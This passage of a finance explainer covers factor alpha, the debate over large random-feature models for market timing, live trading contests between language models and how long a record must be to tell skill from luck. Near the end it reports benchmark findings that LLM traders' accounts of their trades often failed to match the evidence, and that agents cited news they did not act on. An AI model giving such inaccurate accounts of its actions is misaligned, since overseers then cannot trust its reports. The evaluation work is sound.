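The strategy beat the market by 6 points, but an investor could have earned 13 of the strategy's 14 points of return without a forecast, by holding a fixed mix of the three portfolios.

Alpha depends on which factors the researcher includes. If the three factors are uncorrelated, a regression on the market alone gives this strategy an alpha of 4.4%. Adding momentum lowers it to 1.4%, and then adding size lowers it to 1.0%. An investor who can buy a cheap momentum fund should include momentum, because there is no reason to pay a manager for the same return. A researcher testing whether past prices predict returns at all should leave it out, because momentum is itself a prediction of returns from past prices. If the factors include a near copy of the strategy, alpha will be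 almost zero whatever the source of the profit.

A trader who borrows to double every position doubles alpha, exposure and the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_t$. Researchers therefore often compare strategies by the information ratio, which is alpha divided by that standard deviation and does not change with leverage.

The regression also assumes constant exposures. A strategy that holds more of the market in calm months than in volatile ones can have a positive alpha, because a single $\beta$ cannot describe both kinds of month. That alpha may come from a good forecast of returns or from a fixed rule, such as halving the position when volatility doubles.

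### 12,000 predictors and 12 months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that forecasters of the stock market should use the largest model they can compute. Their main experiment covered the US market from 1926 to 2020 and repeated four steps every month:

1. They took 15 standard predictors, 14 from Welch and Goyal's collection and the previous month's market return.
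2. They multiplied the predictors by random weights, added them up, and took the sine and cosine of twice the sum. This made two new predictors, and 6,000 such draws made 12,000. The method has the name random Fourier features.
3. They regressed the latest 12 monthly market returns on the new predictors.
4. They used the resulting forecast as the size of next month's position in the market.

With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Kelly and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the estimates approach the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients, called the ridgeless solution.

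The largest models generally had annual Sharpe ratios above 0.4. Against a constant position in the market, their information ratio was around 0.3, and their alpha had a t-statistic between 2.6 and 2.9. The strategy also cut its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test. Yet out-of-sample R² was clearly negative for most models. Forecasts of the wrong size can produce this combination of positive Sharpe ratios and negative R². An ordinary regression on the 15 original predictors, also with 12 months of data, had an R² of −9,764% and a Sharpe ratio of −0.11.

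Kelly and colleagues explained the result with a theorem. The true relationship between the predictors and returns is unknown and probably not linear. More features approximate it better, and with the right penalty this gain outweighs the extra error from estimating more coefficients, so both R² and the Sharpe ratio rise as the model grows.

Twelve months of data is surprisingly little, because researchers normally expect to need decades to learn anything from predictors such as the dividend-price ratio. These predictors hardly vary within a year, and monthly returns are very noisy.

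### Momentum scaled by volatility

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed what the model does with so little data. Let $Z$ be the table of features, with one row for each training month, $z_t$ the current features and $r$ the 12 past returns. The ridgeless forecast is then

$$\hat r_{t+1} = z_t^\top Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} r = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\, r_{t+1-k}.$$

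It is a weighted average of the last 12 returns, and the weights $w_k$ depend only on the predictors. Roughly speaking, a past month gets a high weight if its predictors resemble the current ones. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

$$e^{-2d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between their two sets of 15 original predictors. (Kelly and colleagues also rescaled the features within each window, which requires a small correction.)

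Because the predictors change slowly, the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight and buys after the market has risen, which is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow and the weights shrink. Similarity falls from 0.84 at a distance of 0.3 to 0.49 at a distance of 0.6. The model then takes smaller positions, and Nagel attributes its reduced positions before recessions to this effect rather than to foresight.

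If this account is right, a rule with no fitted coefficients should do about as well. Nagel used

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{v_t}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\frac{13-k}{78}\,r_{t+1-k},$$

with $v_t$ for the variance of the predictors over the past 12 months, averaged across all 15. The weights decline steadily from the latest month to the oldest. On the actual data this rule had an information ratio of 0.39, against 0.26 for the ridgeless model. With the rule added as a second factor, the model's alpha fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant.

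The model might match closely because it had learned from the data that momentum was profitable. Nagel tested this by adding a random shock with a standard deviation of 10% to each month's market return and reversing 20% of that shock in each of the next two months. High returns now tended to precede low ones, so a model that learned from the data would have stopped buying after rises. The ridgeless model kept buying and lost money.

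He then kept the real returns and replaced the predictors. For each one, he estimated how strongly it depended on its own previous value, and rebuilt the series with the sign of every monthly shock chosen at random. The artificial predictors were as persistent as the real ones and volatile in the same months, but any linear link with returns was gone. The model made almost as much money as before. These are the t-statistics of alpha in the three tests:

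| Data | 12,000 features, against the market | Simple rule, against the market | 12,000 features, with the simple rule as a second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 2.42 | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| Artificial returns with reversals | −1.84 | −4.10 | −0.63 |
| Artificial predictors | 2.16 | 3.68 | 0.81 |

The loss on the artificial returns is just short of conventional statistical significance, but a model that had learned about the reversals should have made a profit.

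Nagel leaves open the possibility that large models are useful. He points to a related study by Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud, who applied random features to individual stocks and found much higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of training data than with 12. A model that is learning should do better with more data, as theirs did, but in the market-timing study the shortest training window did best.

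### Kelly and Malamud's replies and the other critics

At least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025, according to Brown's (2025) newspaper column *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. The economists Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or results. Bryan Kelly also works at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm.

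Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios. The features depend on random weights, so Kelly and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times and averaged the resulting Sharpe ratios. A real investor could instead average the 1,000 forecasts and trade once. This would cancel much of the randomness in the forecasts, which helps small models most because their forecasts vary most from draw to draw. Daniel Buncic found that performance no longer rises with the number of features if the researcher averages the forecasts first.

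Kelly and Malamud answered that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. This is a fair point, since 1,000 models with 12 features each contain 12,000 features in total. It supports the claim that large models do well but does not explain where their profit comes from.

Buncic also criticized the regression for having no intercept, the constant term that lets a model forecast an average return when the predictors give no information. With an intercept, small models had higher Sharpe ratios than large ones. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean seminar slides, Kelly and Malamud reply that they omitted the intercept so that the model would not pick up the momentum effect. They report that models with an intercept behave much like a momentum strategy.

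Other critics questioned whether the data could support such learning:

- Hasan Fallahgoul derived limits on how much a model can learn from samples this small, and concluded that learning complex relationships from them is impossible. He also argued that rescaling the features within each window breaks a condition of the theory.
- Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi showed that errors in the predictors limit the benefit of complexity, because adding predictors can add noise.
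- Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, studied what happens when the link between predictors and returns changes after training. With the original settings, the strategy's average monthly return was about 0.5% in 1975–1989, 7% in 2005–2019 and 4% over the whole record. These are raw returns, so part of the difference may reflect the market.

Kelly and Malamud ran their own placebo test. They generated artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but had random shocks of constant average size, and the profit disappeared. This seems to show that the model needs the real predictors. Nagel replied that keeping the average size constant also removes the periods of high and low volatility, and with them the volatility scaling that the strategy relies on. His own placebo predictors kept those periods, and the profit survived. However,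 he acknowledges that his predictors may also have kept some real information, since a predictor's volatility might help to forecast returns.

### The average of the last 12 returns

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, proposed an even simpler explanation. They proved that if the predictors have no predictive value, the best ridge penalty is infinite, so a model with an intercept forecasts the average return of its training window. When that window is 12 months, the forecast is a simple momentum signal.

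They added an intercept to the model and set the penalty to the value that had produced the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study. They then compared the strategy with one that simply uses the average of the last 12 returns as its position:

| Period | Sharpe ratio, market | Sharpe ratio, 12-month average | Sharpe ratio, 12,000 features | Alpha t-statistic, market as only factor | Alpha t-statistic, with the 12-month average added |
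|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |

The two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.97 over the full record. A factor that similar would remove the alpha of almost any strategy, but the result is informative because the 12-month average uses none of the 15 predictors. After 1975 neither strategy had a significant alpha, and both had lower Sharpe ratios than the market. Nagel likewise found that nearly all of the model's abnormal gains came before the 1970s.

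Guo and colleagues also used the data to choose the penalty. Each month they fitted the model on 11 months of data, tested various penalties on the twelfth, and kept the best one. In 48% of months they ended up with the largest penalty available, which makes the model ignore its predictors.

In their placebo test, they replaced each month's predictors with those of a random 12-month block from another part of the record and left the returns in place. They repeated the whole backtest 100 times. About two thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the one with the real predictors. About 95 had an alpha against the market with a t-statistic above 2.8, so a researcher who looked only at that regression would have found statistically significant market timing even though the predictors came from the wrong periods.

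Their model has an intercept, so shuffling the predictors could not remove its momentum, and Kelly and Malamud's objection to intercepts applies. Guo and colleagues respond that the original model resembles the 12-month average even without an intercept, because its features do not average zero, and that it loses its forecasting power when the features do average zero.

The three placebo tests reached different results because they preserved different things:

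| Artificial predictors | What they keep | Effect on the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Malamud: new random shocks | Persistence | Disappears |
| Nagel: real shocks with random signs | Persistence and the timing of volatility | Barely changes |
| Guo and colleagues: real predictors from another time, in a model with an intercept | Patterns within each 12 months | Does not fall |

A placebo that destroys too much makes a fixed pattern look like a forecast, and one that destroys too little has the opposite effect. The artificial returns avoid this problem because the researcher knows in advance which strategy should win. Together, the tests support the critics' view that the profit in this case came mainly from the market's own past returns. They do not settle whether large models can forecast better with more data, and Kelly still argues for bigger models, as he did at a 2026 conference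 covered in Hedge Fund Alpha's *AQR’s Bryan Kelly On The Virtue Of Complexity*.

### Language-model traders against random choices

The same questions apply to language models that trade. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on the rally of 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agents could hold up to ten of the benchmark's 56 stocks at a time and could not sell short. The study includes 91 runs.

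In 2022 all six models lost less than a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which might look like skill. These are the averages of the runs with hidden names:

| Model, 2022 | Return (%) | Market beta | Alpha (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1.4 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.4 | 0.55 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.6 | 0.25 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −3.7 | 0.29 | −3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −5.3 | 0.58 | −1.0 |
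| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.4 | 0.46 | −8.9 |
| S&P 500 fund | −18.6 | 1 | 0 |

The agents lost less because they held a lot of cash and, in several cases, avoided the growth stocks that fell most. Cash did not help them in 2020, when on average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year, more than any model.

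Wang's regression used four factors: the market, size, growth and momentum. No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. The lack of significance is weak evidence about any one run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 points a year, so even a real alpha of 10% would usually not have been significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their absolute size. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Chinese shares.

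Wang also compared each purchase and sale with 1,000 random alternatives that kept the day and direction of the trade but replaced the stock with another from the same sector. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these alternatives on average. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile, which is within the range of about 44 to 56 that chance alone would produce 95% of the time if the runs were independent.

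The stocks the agents bought beat the index because the list they chose from consists of today's largest companies. Over the 20 trading days after a purchase, those stocks beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01 points, with a t-statistic of 2.8. But the stocks the agents sold also beat it, by 0.94 points. Choosing which stocks to buy and which to sell therefore added almost nothing, which a comparison with the index alone would not have shown.

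### Removing one input at a time

A researcher can also remove one input and rerun the strategy, a test called an ablation in machine learning. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade all three periods again without headlines, and also with each stock's headlines replaced by another stock's. Each variant had 18 runs, paired with normal runs of the same model and period.

Without headlines, the average return changed by −0.3 percentage points (interval −3.4 to +2.7). With the wrong company's headlines, it changed by −2.2 points (interval −5.3 to +1.1). The intervals are wide, so the headlines may still have had a modest benefit. But the returns of individual trades did not get worse, although the agents had cited news as the reason for 29% of their normal decisions.

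The ablation also tests such stated reasons. The agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had recent bad news when they could see headlines, and 31.2% when the headlines were hidden. They were apparently reacting to the price drop, which they could see either way. Those stocks went on to beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.09 points over the next 20 trading days, so selling them was not a good decision.

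Removing an input can change how much an agent invests as well as what it buys. Without headlines, GPT-5.6 Luna held 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash held 6.4 points less. In a rising market, this would make news look harmful for Luna and useful for Flash, even if neither model chose better or worse stocks. Real company names raised the average return by 1.3 percentage points, but they also increased exposure to the market, with a higher beta in 38 of 43 pairs of runs.

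The same confusion can affect tests of instructions. In a pilot study, Wang gave three models four risk rules, such as a limit on the size of each holding and a minimum amount of cash in uncertain markets. The rules raised the return by 7.3 points on average. Wang then split the gain, measured as 9.0 points in summed daily returns, into its sources:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Average share of money in stocks | 4.6 |
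| Timing of that share | 3.7 |
| Choice of stocks | 1.0 |
| Trades at the open on decision days | −0.3 |

A second study tested the same rules with only GPT-5.6 Luna and two runs per period. This time the rules lowered the return by 7.5 points on average, raising it by 12.6 points in 2022 and lowering it by 25.5 in 2020. Simply telling the model to keep 30% of the money in cash raised the return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 in 2020.

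## How long a record is needed to tell skill from luck

Chance can produce a profit in any trading record, and a large profit in a short one. In Wang's benchmark, changing only the random seed moved a model's return by 5.2 percentage points on average. The length of record needed to rule out luck depends mainly on the strategy's Sharpe ratio, and for most strategies it is several years. Public trading contests between language models have mostly lasted two to ten weeks.

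### From the Sharpe ratio to the t-statistic

Suppose a strategy has $n$ daily excess returns with an average of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $s$. The standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt n$, so the t-statistic is $\sqrt n\,\bar r/s$. The annual Sharpe ratio is $\sqrt{252}\,\bar r/s$, and a record of $Y$ years has $n = 252Y$ days. Therefore

$$t = \text{Sharpe} \times \sqrt{Y}.$$

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that the Sharpe ratio is a rescaled t-statistic. Its standard error after $Y$ years is about $1/\sqrt Y$, so after one year the 95% interval is about 3.9 wide. Wang found the same median width across 26 backtests of roughly a year each.

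A strategy with a true ratio of $S$ has an expected t-statistic of 2 after $(2/S)^2$ years, but its measured t-statistic has only a 50% chance of being at least 2 at that point. For an 80% chance, the expected t-statistic must be about 2.84, which takes twice as long.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of t above 2 | Expected t after two weeks |
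|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 50 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.49 |

The US stock market has a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.4. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* treats true ratios much above 2.5 as unlikely.

Comparing two strategies can take longer still. If their returns have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios over $Y$ years is about $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/Y}$. Telling a ratio of 1 from one of 0.6 takes 25 years at a correlation of 0.5 and five years at 0.9. A high correlation helps because market movements that affect both strategies cancel out in the difference.

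### Autocorrelated returns and fat tails

These formulas assume that each period's return is independent of the one before. Funds that hold rarely traded assets often violate this, because they value the assets at old prices and so spread one month's loss over several months of reported returns. The reported returns then look too smooth. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying a monthly ratio by $\sqrt{12}$ is wrong in such cases. To convert a ratio for one period into a ratio for $q$ periods, the correct factor is

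$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q + 2\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}(q-j)\rho_j}},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between returns $j$ periods apart. If only neighboring months are correlated, at 0.2, the factor is 2.96 instead of 3.46, so the usual method overstates the annual ratio by 17%. Lo found that it can overstate a hedge fund's ratio by as much as 65%, and that the correction can greatly change the ranking of funds. Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect.

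The t-statistic needs a similar correction. If returns in neighboring months have a correlation of 0.2, a fund with an uncorrected ratio of 1 needs 5.6 years instead of 4 to reach an expected t of 2. According to *Standard errors of risk and performance estimators for serially dependent returns*, the usual standard errors are often much too small even when the correlation seems minor. To compare two strategies, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend a bootstrap that estimates uncertainty by resampling the record in a way that preserves the dependence between periods.

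Fat tails, meaning frequent extreme returns, also make the ratio less certain. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado included them in a formula for the minimum track record length, which *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses as one of its checks on a strategy. For 95% confidence that the true ratio is above zero, the number of periods is

$$1 + \left(1 - \gamma_3 S + \frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}S^2\right)\left(\frac{1.645}{S}\right)^2.$$

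Here $S$ is the measured ratio per period, $\gamma_3$ is the skewness (negative if large losses are more common than large gains) and $\gamma_4$ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for fat tails. The formula does not adjust for the number of strategies a researcher tried.

A strategy with a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 2 and monthly data needs a record of about 10 months to tell skill from luck if its returns are normal, and about 25 months if they have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10. For daily returns and an annual ratio of 1, a kurtosis of 10 lengthens the required record by less than 1%, so skewness usually matters more.

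The formula cannot account for a loss that has not happened yet. A strategy might gain 0.4% in a typical month and have a 1 in 50 chance each month of losing 19.6%. Its expected profit is zero, but it has a 62% chance of going two years without a loss. Its record would then show a steady gain every month, with no sign of skewness.

### More bets and more frequent data

A record becomes informative faster if it contains more independent bets. If each bet has an average profit of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then after $N$ bets

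$$t \approx \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt N.$$

A trader who wins 53% of even-money bets has an average profit of 0.06 per unit staked and a standard deviation of about 1, so the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about 1,100 bets. That takes 21 years at one bet a week, or 11 weeks at 20 bets per trading day.

Trades that depend on the same event count as fewer bets. If the results of $N$ trades have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth about

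$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe an extreme case. Their company ran 3,505 accounts in which copies of one language model traded joke cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days. On March 1, 1,544 of the accounts bought the same token within an hour. A researcher who treated those purchases as 1,544 independent bets would overstate the evidence enormously.

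A second group of agents, which traded mostly simulated money for 69 days, made a profit on 41% of 353 completed trades over four days. Human retail traders on the same exchange made a profit on 50% of theirs. The gap is 3.4 standard errors if the trades are independent. With an average correlation of only 0.02 between trades, the 353 trades carry as much information as 44 independent ones, and the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. Barton and colleagues therefore calculate their uncertainty from differences between days rather than between trades. They also withdrew two claims that particular kinds of agents were profitable, after checking which dates the profits came from. Neither group of agents showed any skill at predicting price direction.

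Recording the same positions more often improves the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of the average return. When a trader holds one share for five years, its average growth rate depends only on the first and last prices. If the share's volatility is 20% a year, the standard error of that average is $20/\sqrt5 \approx 9$ percentage points, whether prices are recorded monthly or every minute.

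### The Diebold-Mariano test

To compare two forecasts over the same periods, the standard method is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It works with almost any measure of loss. The researcher calculates the difference $d_t = L_{1,t} - L_{2,t}$ between the two forecasts' losses in each period and divides its average by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}.$$

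Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart, and $h$ is the number of periods between the forecast and the outcome. The covariances matter because 20-day-ahead forecasts made every day overlap, and their errors tend to be correlated. If the forecasts are equally good, the statistic approximately follows the standard normal distribution in a long record.

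The loss can be squared error or the negative of the trader's profit. For one-period-ahead forecasts, when a strategy is compared with staying out of the market, the statistic is the t-statistic of the strategy's returns. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) uses the same parallel in reverse, treating one forecast's gains in accuracy over another as returns and calculating their Sharpe ratio.

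When a forecast $f$ has the right size, profit is the more powerful measure. Against a forecast of zero return, the difference in squared error is

$$r^2 - (r-f)^2 = 2fr - f^2.$$

A trader whose position is proportional to the forecast earns $fr$. Since $fr$ and $f^2$ have the same average for such a forecast, subtracting $f^2$ halves the average of $2fr$ but leaves almost all of its noise. The squared-error test therefore has half the expected t-statistic and needs a record four times as long. These are the figures for a normally distributed daily forecast with an R² of 0.4%, which corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 1:

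| What the test compares | Trading days until the expected t is 2 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, position proportional to the forecast | 1,000 | 4 |
| Profit, position based on the sign only | 1,570 | 6 |
| Squared error | 4,000 | 16 |

A model with estimated coefficients has a larger squared error than a simple benchmark even when the two would be equally good with the true coefficients. Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction to the squared-error test for this in 2007, which adds $f^2$ back to the difference. With a benchmark of zero, this leaves $2fr$, so the corrected test is the same as testing whether the proportional trader makes money.

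A test of squared errors has more power than a test of profits when better forecasts rarely change the trades. Suppose that the price gap between two hours of the day averages 50 euros, and two forecasters predict it with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviations are 10 and 12 euros. Both almost always forecast a positive gap, so a battery operator makes the same trades with either, and no record of profits will show which forecaster is better. Their squared errors differ by 44 on average, and the expected t-statistic for that difference reaches 2 after about 130 days.

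### Foresight Arena and small gains over the market

Prediction markets offer many separate bets in a short time. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events listed on Polymarket, a prediction market. The agents commit to their probabilities before the deadline. An agent's Alpha Score is the market price's Brier score minus the agent's, so a positive score means that the agent was more accurate than the market. This score is not the same as the alpha of a trading strategy.

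For one event with a true probability of $q$, a market price of $b$ and a forecast of $p$, the variance of the score is $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events are as uncertain as a coin toss, that forecasts differ from the price by 15 points, and that the outcomes are independent. For an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage $A$ at the 5% level, the agent then needs about

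$$n = \frac{0.139}{A^2}$$

predictions. An advantage of 0.02 takes 348 predictions, and one of 0.01 takes 1,392. In their simulations, the differences between the market and agents resembling current language models were only 0.003 to 0.008, which take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect. At 200 rounds of seven events a year, the rate they consider achievable, that is a wait of 1.6 to 11 years. Several markets on the same election would lengthen it.

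A trader could detect some of these advantages much sooner by measuring profit. If each forecast is 15 points from the price, the Alpha Score equals 0.3 times the average profit from buying one contract on the forecaster's side, minus 0.0225. A score of 0.005 corresponds to a profit of about 9 cents per contract before fees. Detecting that profit takes about 180 bets, compared with 5,567 for the score. An agent with a score of zero would still earn 7.5 cents per contract before fees. Both agents are right to disagree with the market but disagree too strongly, which worsens their Brier scores but doesn't reduce their profit on a fixed stake.

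A live contest between human and AI forecasters shows how hard it is to tell a small gap in skill from luck. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is consistent with a true gap of about 6 points in either direction. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which was statistically significant.

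### Live trading contests

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, gave six language models $10,000 of real money each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days from October 18, 2025. The models could borrow up to 20 times their capital. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. The contest had no buy-and-hold comparison.

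The final ranking in a 17-day crypto trading contest between LLMs is weak evidence of skill. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by October 27, about a week before the end. Even a trader with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 would reach a t-statistic of 2 in only about 7% of contests this long, compared with 2% for a trader with no skill.

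The contest gave better evidence on trading costs, because a short record can measure them almost exactly. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, or 17% of its starting capital, and Gemini paid $1,331 on 238 trades. Nof1 found that fees had wiped out many small gains in early runs.

The next contest, Season 1.5, began on November 20, 2025, and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens linked to US technology shares under four sets of rules, with $10,000 in each of the 32 accounts. Only six accounts made money, and together the accounts lost about a third of their capital. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across its four accounts and 35% in the one where it could see its rivals' results. Because all the accounts traded over the same two weeks, they provide far less evidence than 32 separate contests would. Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to make it longer and add control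 groups.

In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models traded 15 US stocks for 50 trading days from August 18, 2025. All 21 made money, with annual Sharpe ratios from 0.60 to 2.64, probably because the market rose and they could not sell short. With 50 days of data, the standard error of each ratio is about 2.2, so even the highest has a t-statistic of about 1.2. The standard deviation across the 21 ratios is only 0.63. Equally skilled models would show this much spread by chance if their daily returns had a correlation of about 0.92, which is plausible for accounts that hold the same few stocks.

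Yu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets, and concluded that success in one does not carry over to the other. But a correlation across 21 models has a standard error of about 0.22, and noise in the ratios pulls it toward zero, so skill could carry over to some extent without showing up in these data.

For six weeks from April 2026, ten AI models traded currencies, a stock index and precious metals in live markets, starting with $100,000 each. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports returns from +9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, although it also names Kimi as the model with the strongest return. Among ten traders without skill, the best and worst would on average also end up 25 percentage points apart if their accounts had an annual volatility of about 24%. Major currencies usually move by less than 10%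 a year, so someone trading them would have to borrow to reach that volatility, and several of the models did borrow. HKU Business School warns against treating six weeks as a measure of long-term ability.

*LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models on cryptocurrencies and US shares with simulated money from April 13 to May 13, 2026. The table shows the annual Sharpe ratio that a trader would need in each contest for an expected t-statistic of 2:

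| Contest | Start | Length | Models | Sharpe ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench | August 2025 | 50 trading days | 21 | 4.5 |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | October 2025 | 17 days | 6 | 9.3 |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | November 2025 | about 2 weeks | 8 | 10.2 |
| LiveMACE | April 2026 | 30 days | 5 | 7.0 |
| HKU Business School | April 2026 | 6 weeks | 10 | 5.9 |

Every figure is well above the 2.5 that a very good strategy might have. Counting winners across contests does not solve the problem either. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor in May 2026. Each contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them.

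### One market path and models that go out of date

Live trading prevents look-ahead bias but does not reduce noise, and it tests every model on a single sequence of prices. Running the models at the same time makes comparisons fairer, but the result may reflect which model's trading style suited the market in those weeks. Claude, for example, rarely sold short in Alpha Arena's first season, so its result depended heavily on whether prices rose.

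Nobody can rerun a live contest for a newer model, and models go out of date before their records are long enough to tell skill from luck. A trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would need four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and all six models from Alpha Arena's first season have newer versions. A developer could keep a trading system running and replace the model inside it, but the record would then describe the system rather than any one model.

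Some recent benchmarks also score trading decisions, which provide more data than returns do. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models in the live Chinese stock market and checked whether each trade matched the model's report of it, the available evidence and the state of the account. Of 1,070 trades, 73% failed at least one check, and the rate for individual models ranged from 52% to 91%. If the trades were independent, the standard error of the overall rate would be only 1.4 percentage points. *LiveMACE* also scores how well models use tools, remember information and follow rules. Such scores can reveal an unreliable agent within weeks, but an agent that passes every check may still be unable to predict prices.

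## Searching many strategies and reporting the best

A researcher who tries many strategies on the same data and reports the most profitable one will usually report a profit, even if none of the strategies has any merit. Choosing a strategy because it fits chance features of past data is called backtest overfitting. The usual t-statistic does not reveal it, because the test is valid only if the researcher chose the strategy before seeing its past results.

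### One hundred strategies without skill

Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent strategies on five years of data, and every one has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured annual ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$. The chance that at least one strategy has a t-statistic above 2 is 90%.

The expected ratio of the best of $N$ such strategies is approximately

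$$\sigma\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point of the standard normal distribution, and $e \approx 2.718$. For 100 strategies the bracket is $0.423 \times 2.33 + 0.577 \times 2.68 \approx 2.53$, so the best one should show a ratio of about $0.447 \times 2.53 \approx 1.13$. That is nearly three times the ratio of the US stock market, and the strategy's expected future ratio is still zero.

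| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

Most of the inflation in the best result comes from the first few dozen trials. With five years of data, trying about 45 strategies is enough to raise the expected best Sharpe ratio to 1, and going from 100 strategies to 10,000 adds only another 0.6.

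### Trials that nobody counts

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares reporting the best of many strategies to a newsletter scam. A fraudster tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who received the correct forecast. If the list starts with 1,024 people, after ten weeks one of them has received ten correct forecasts in a row. That person cannot judge the record without knowing how many people were on the original list.

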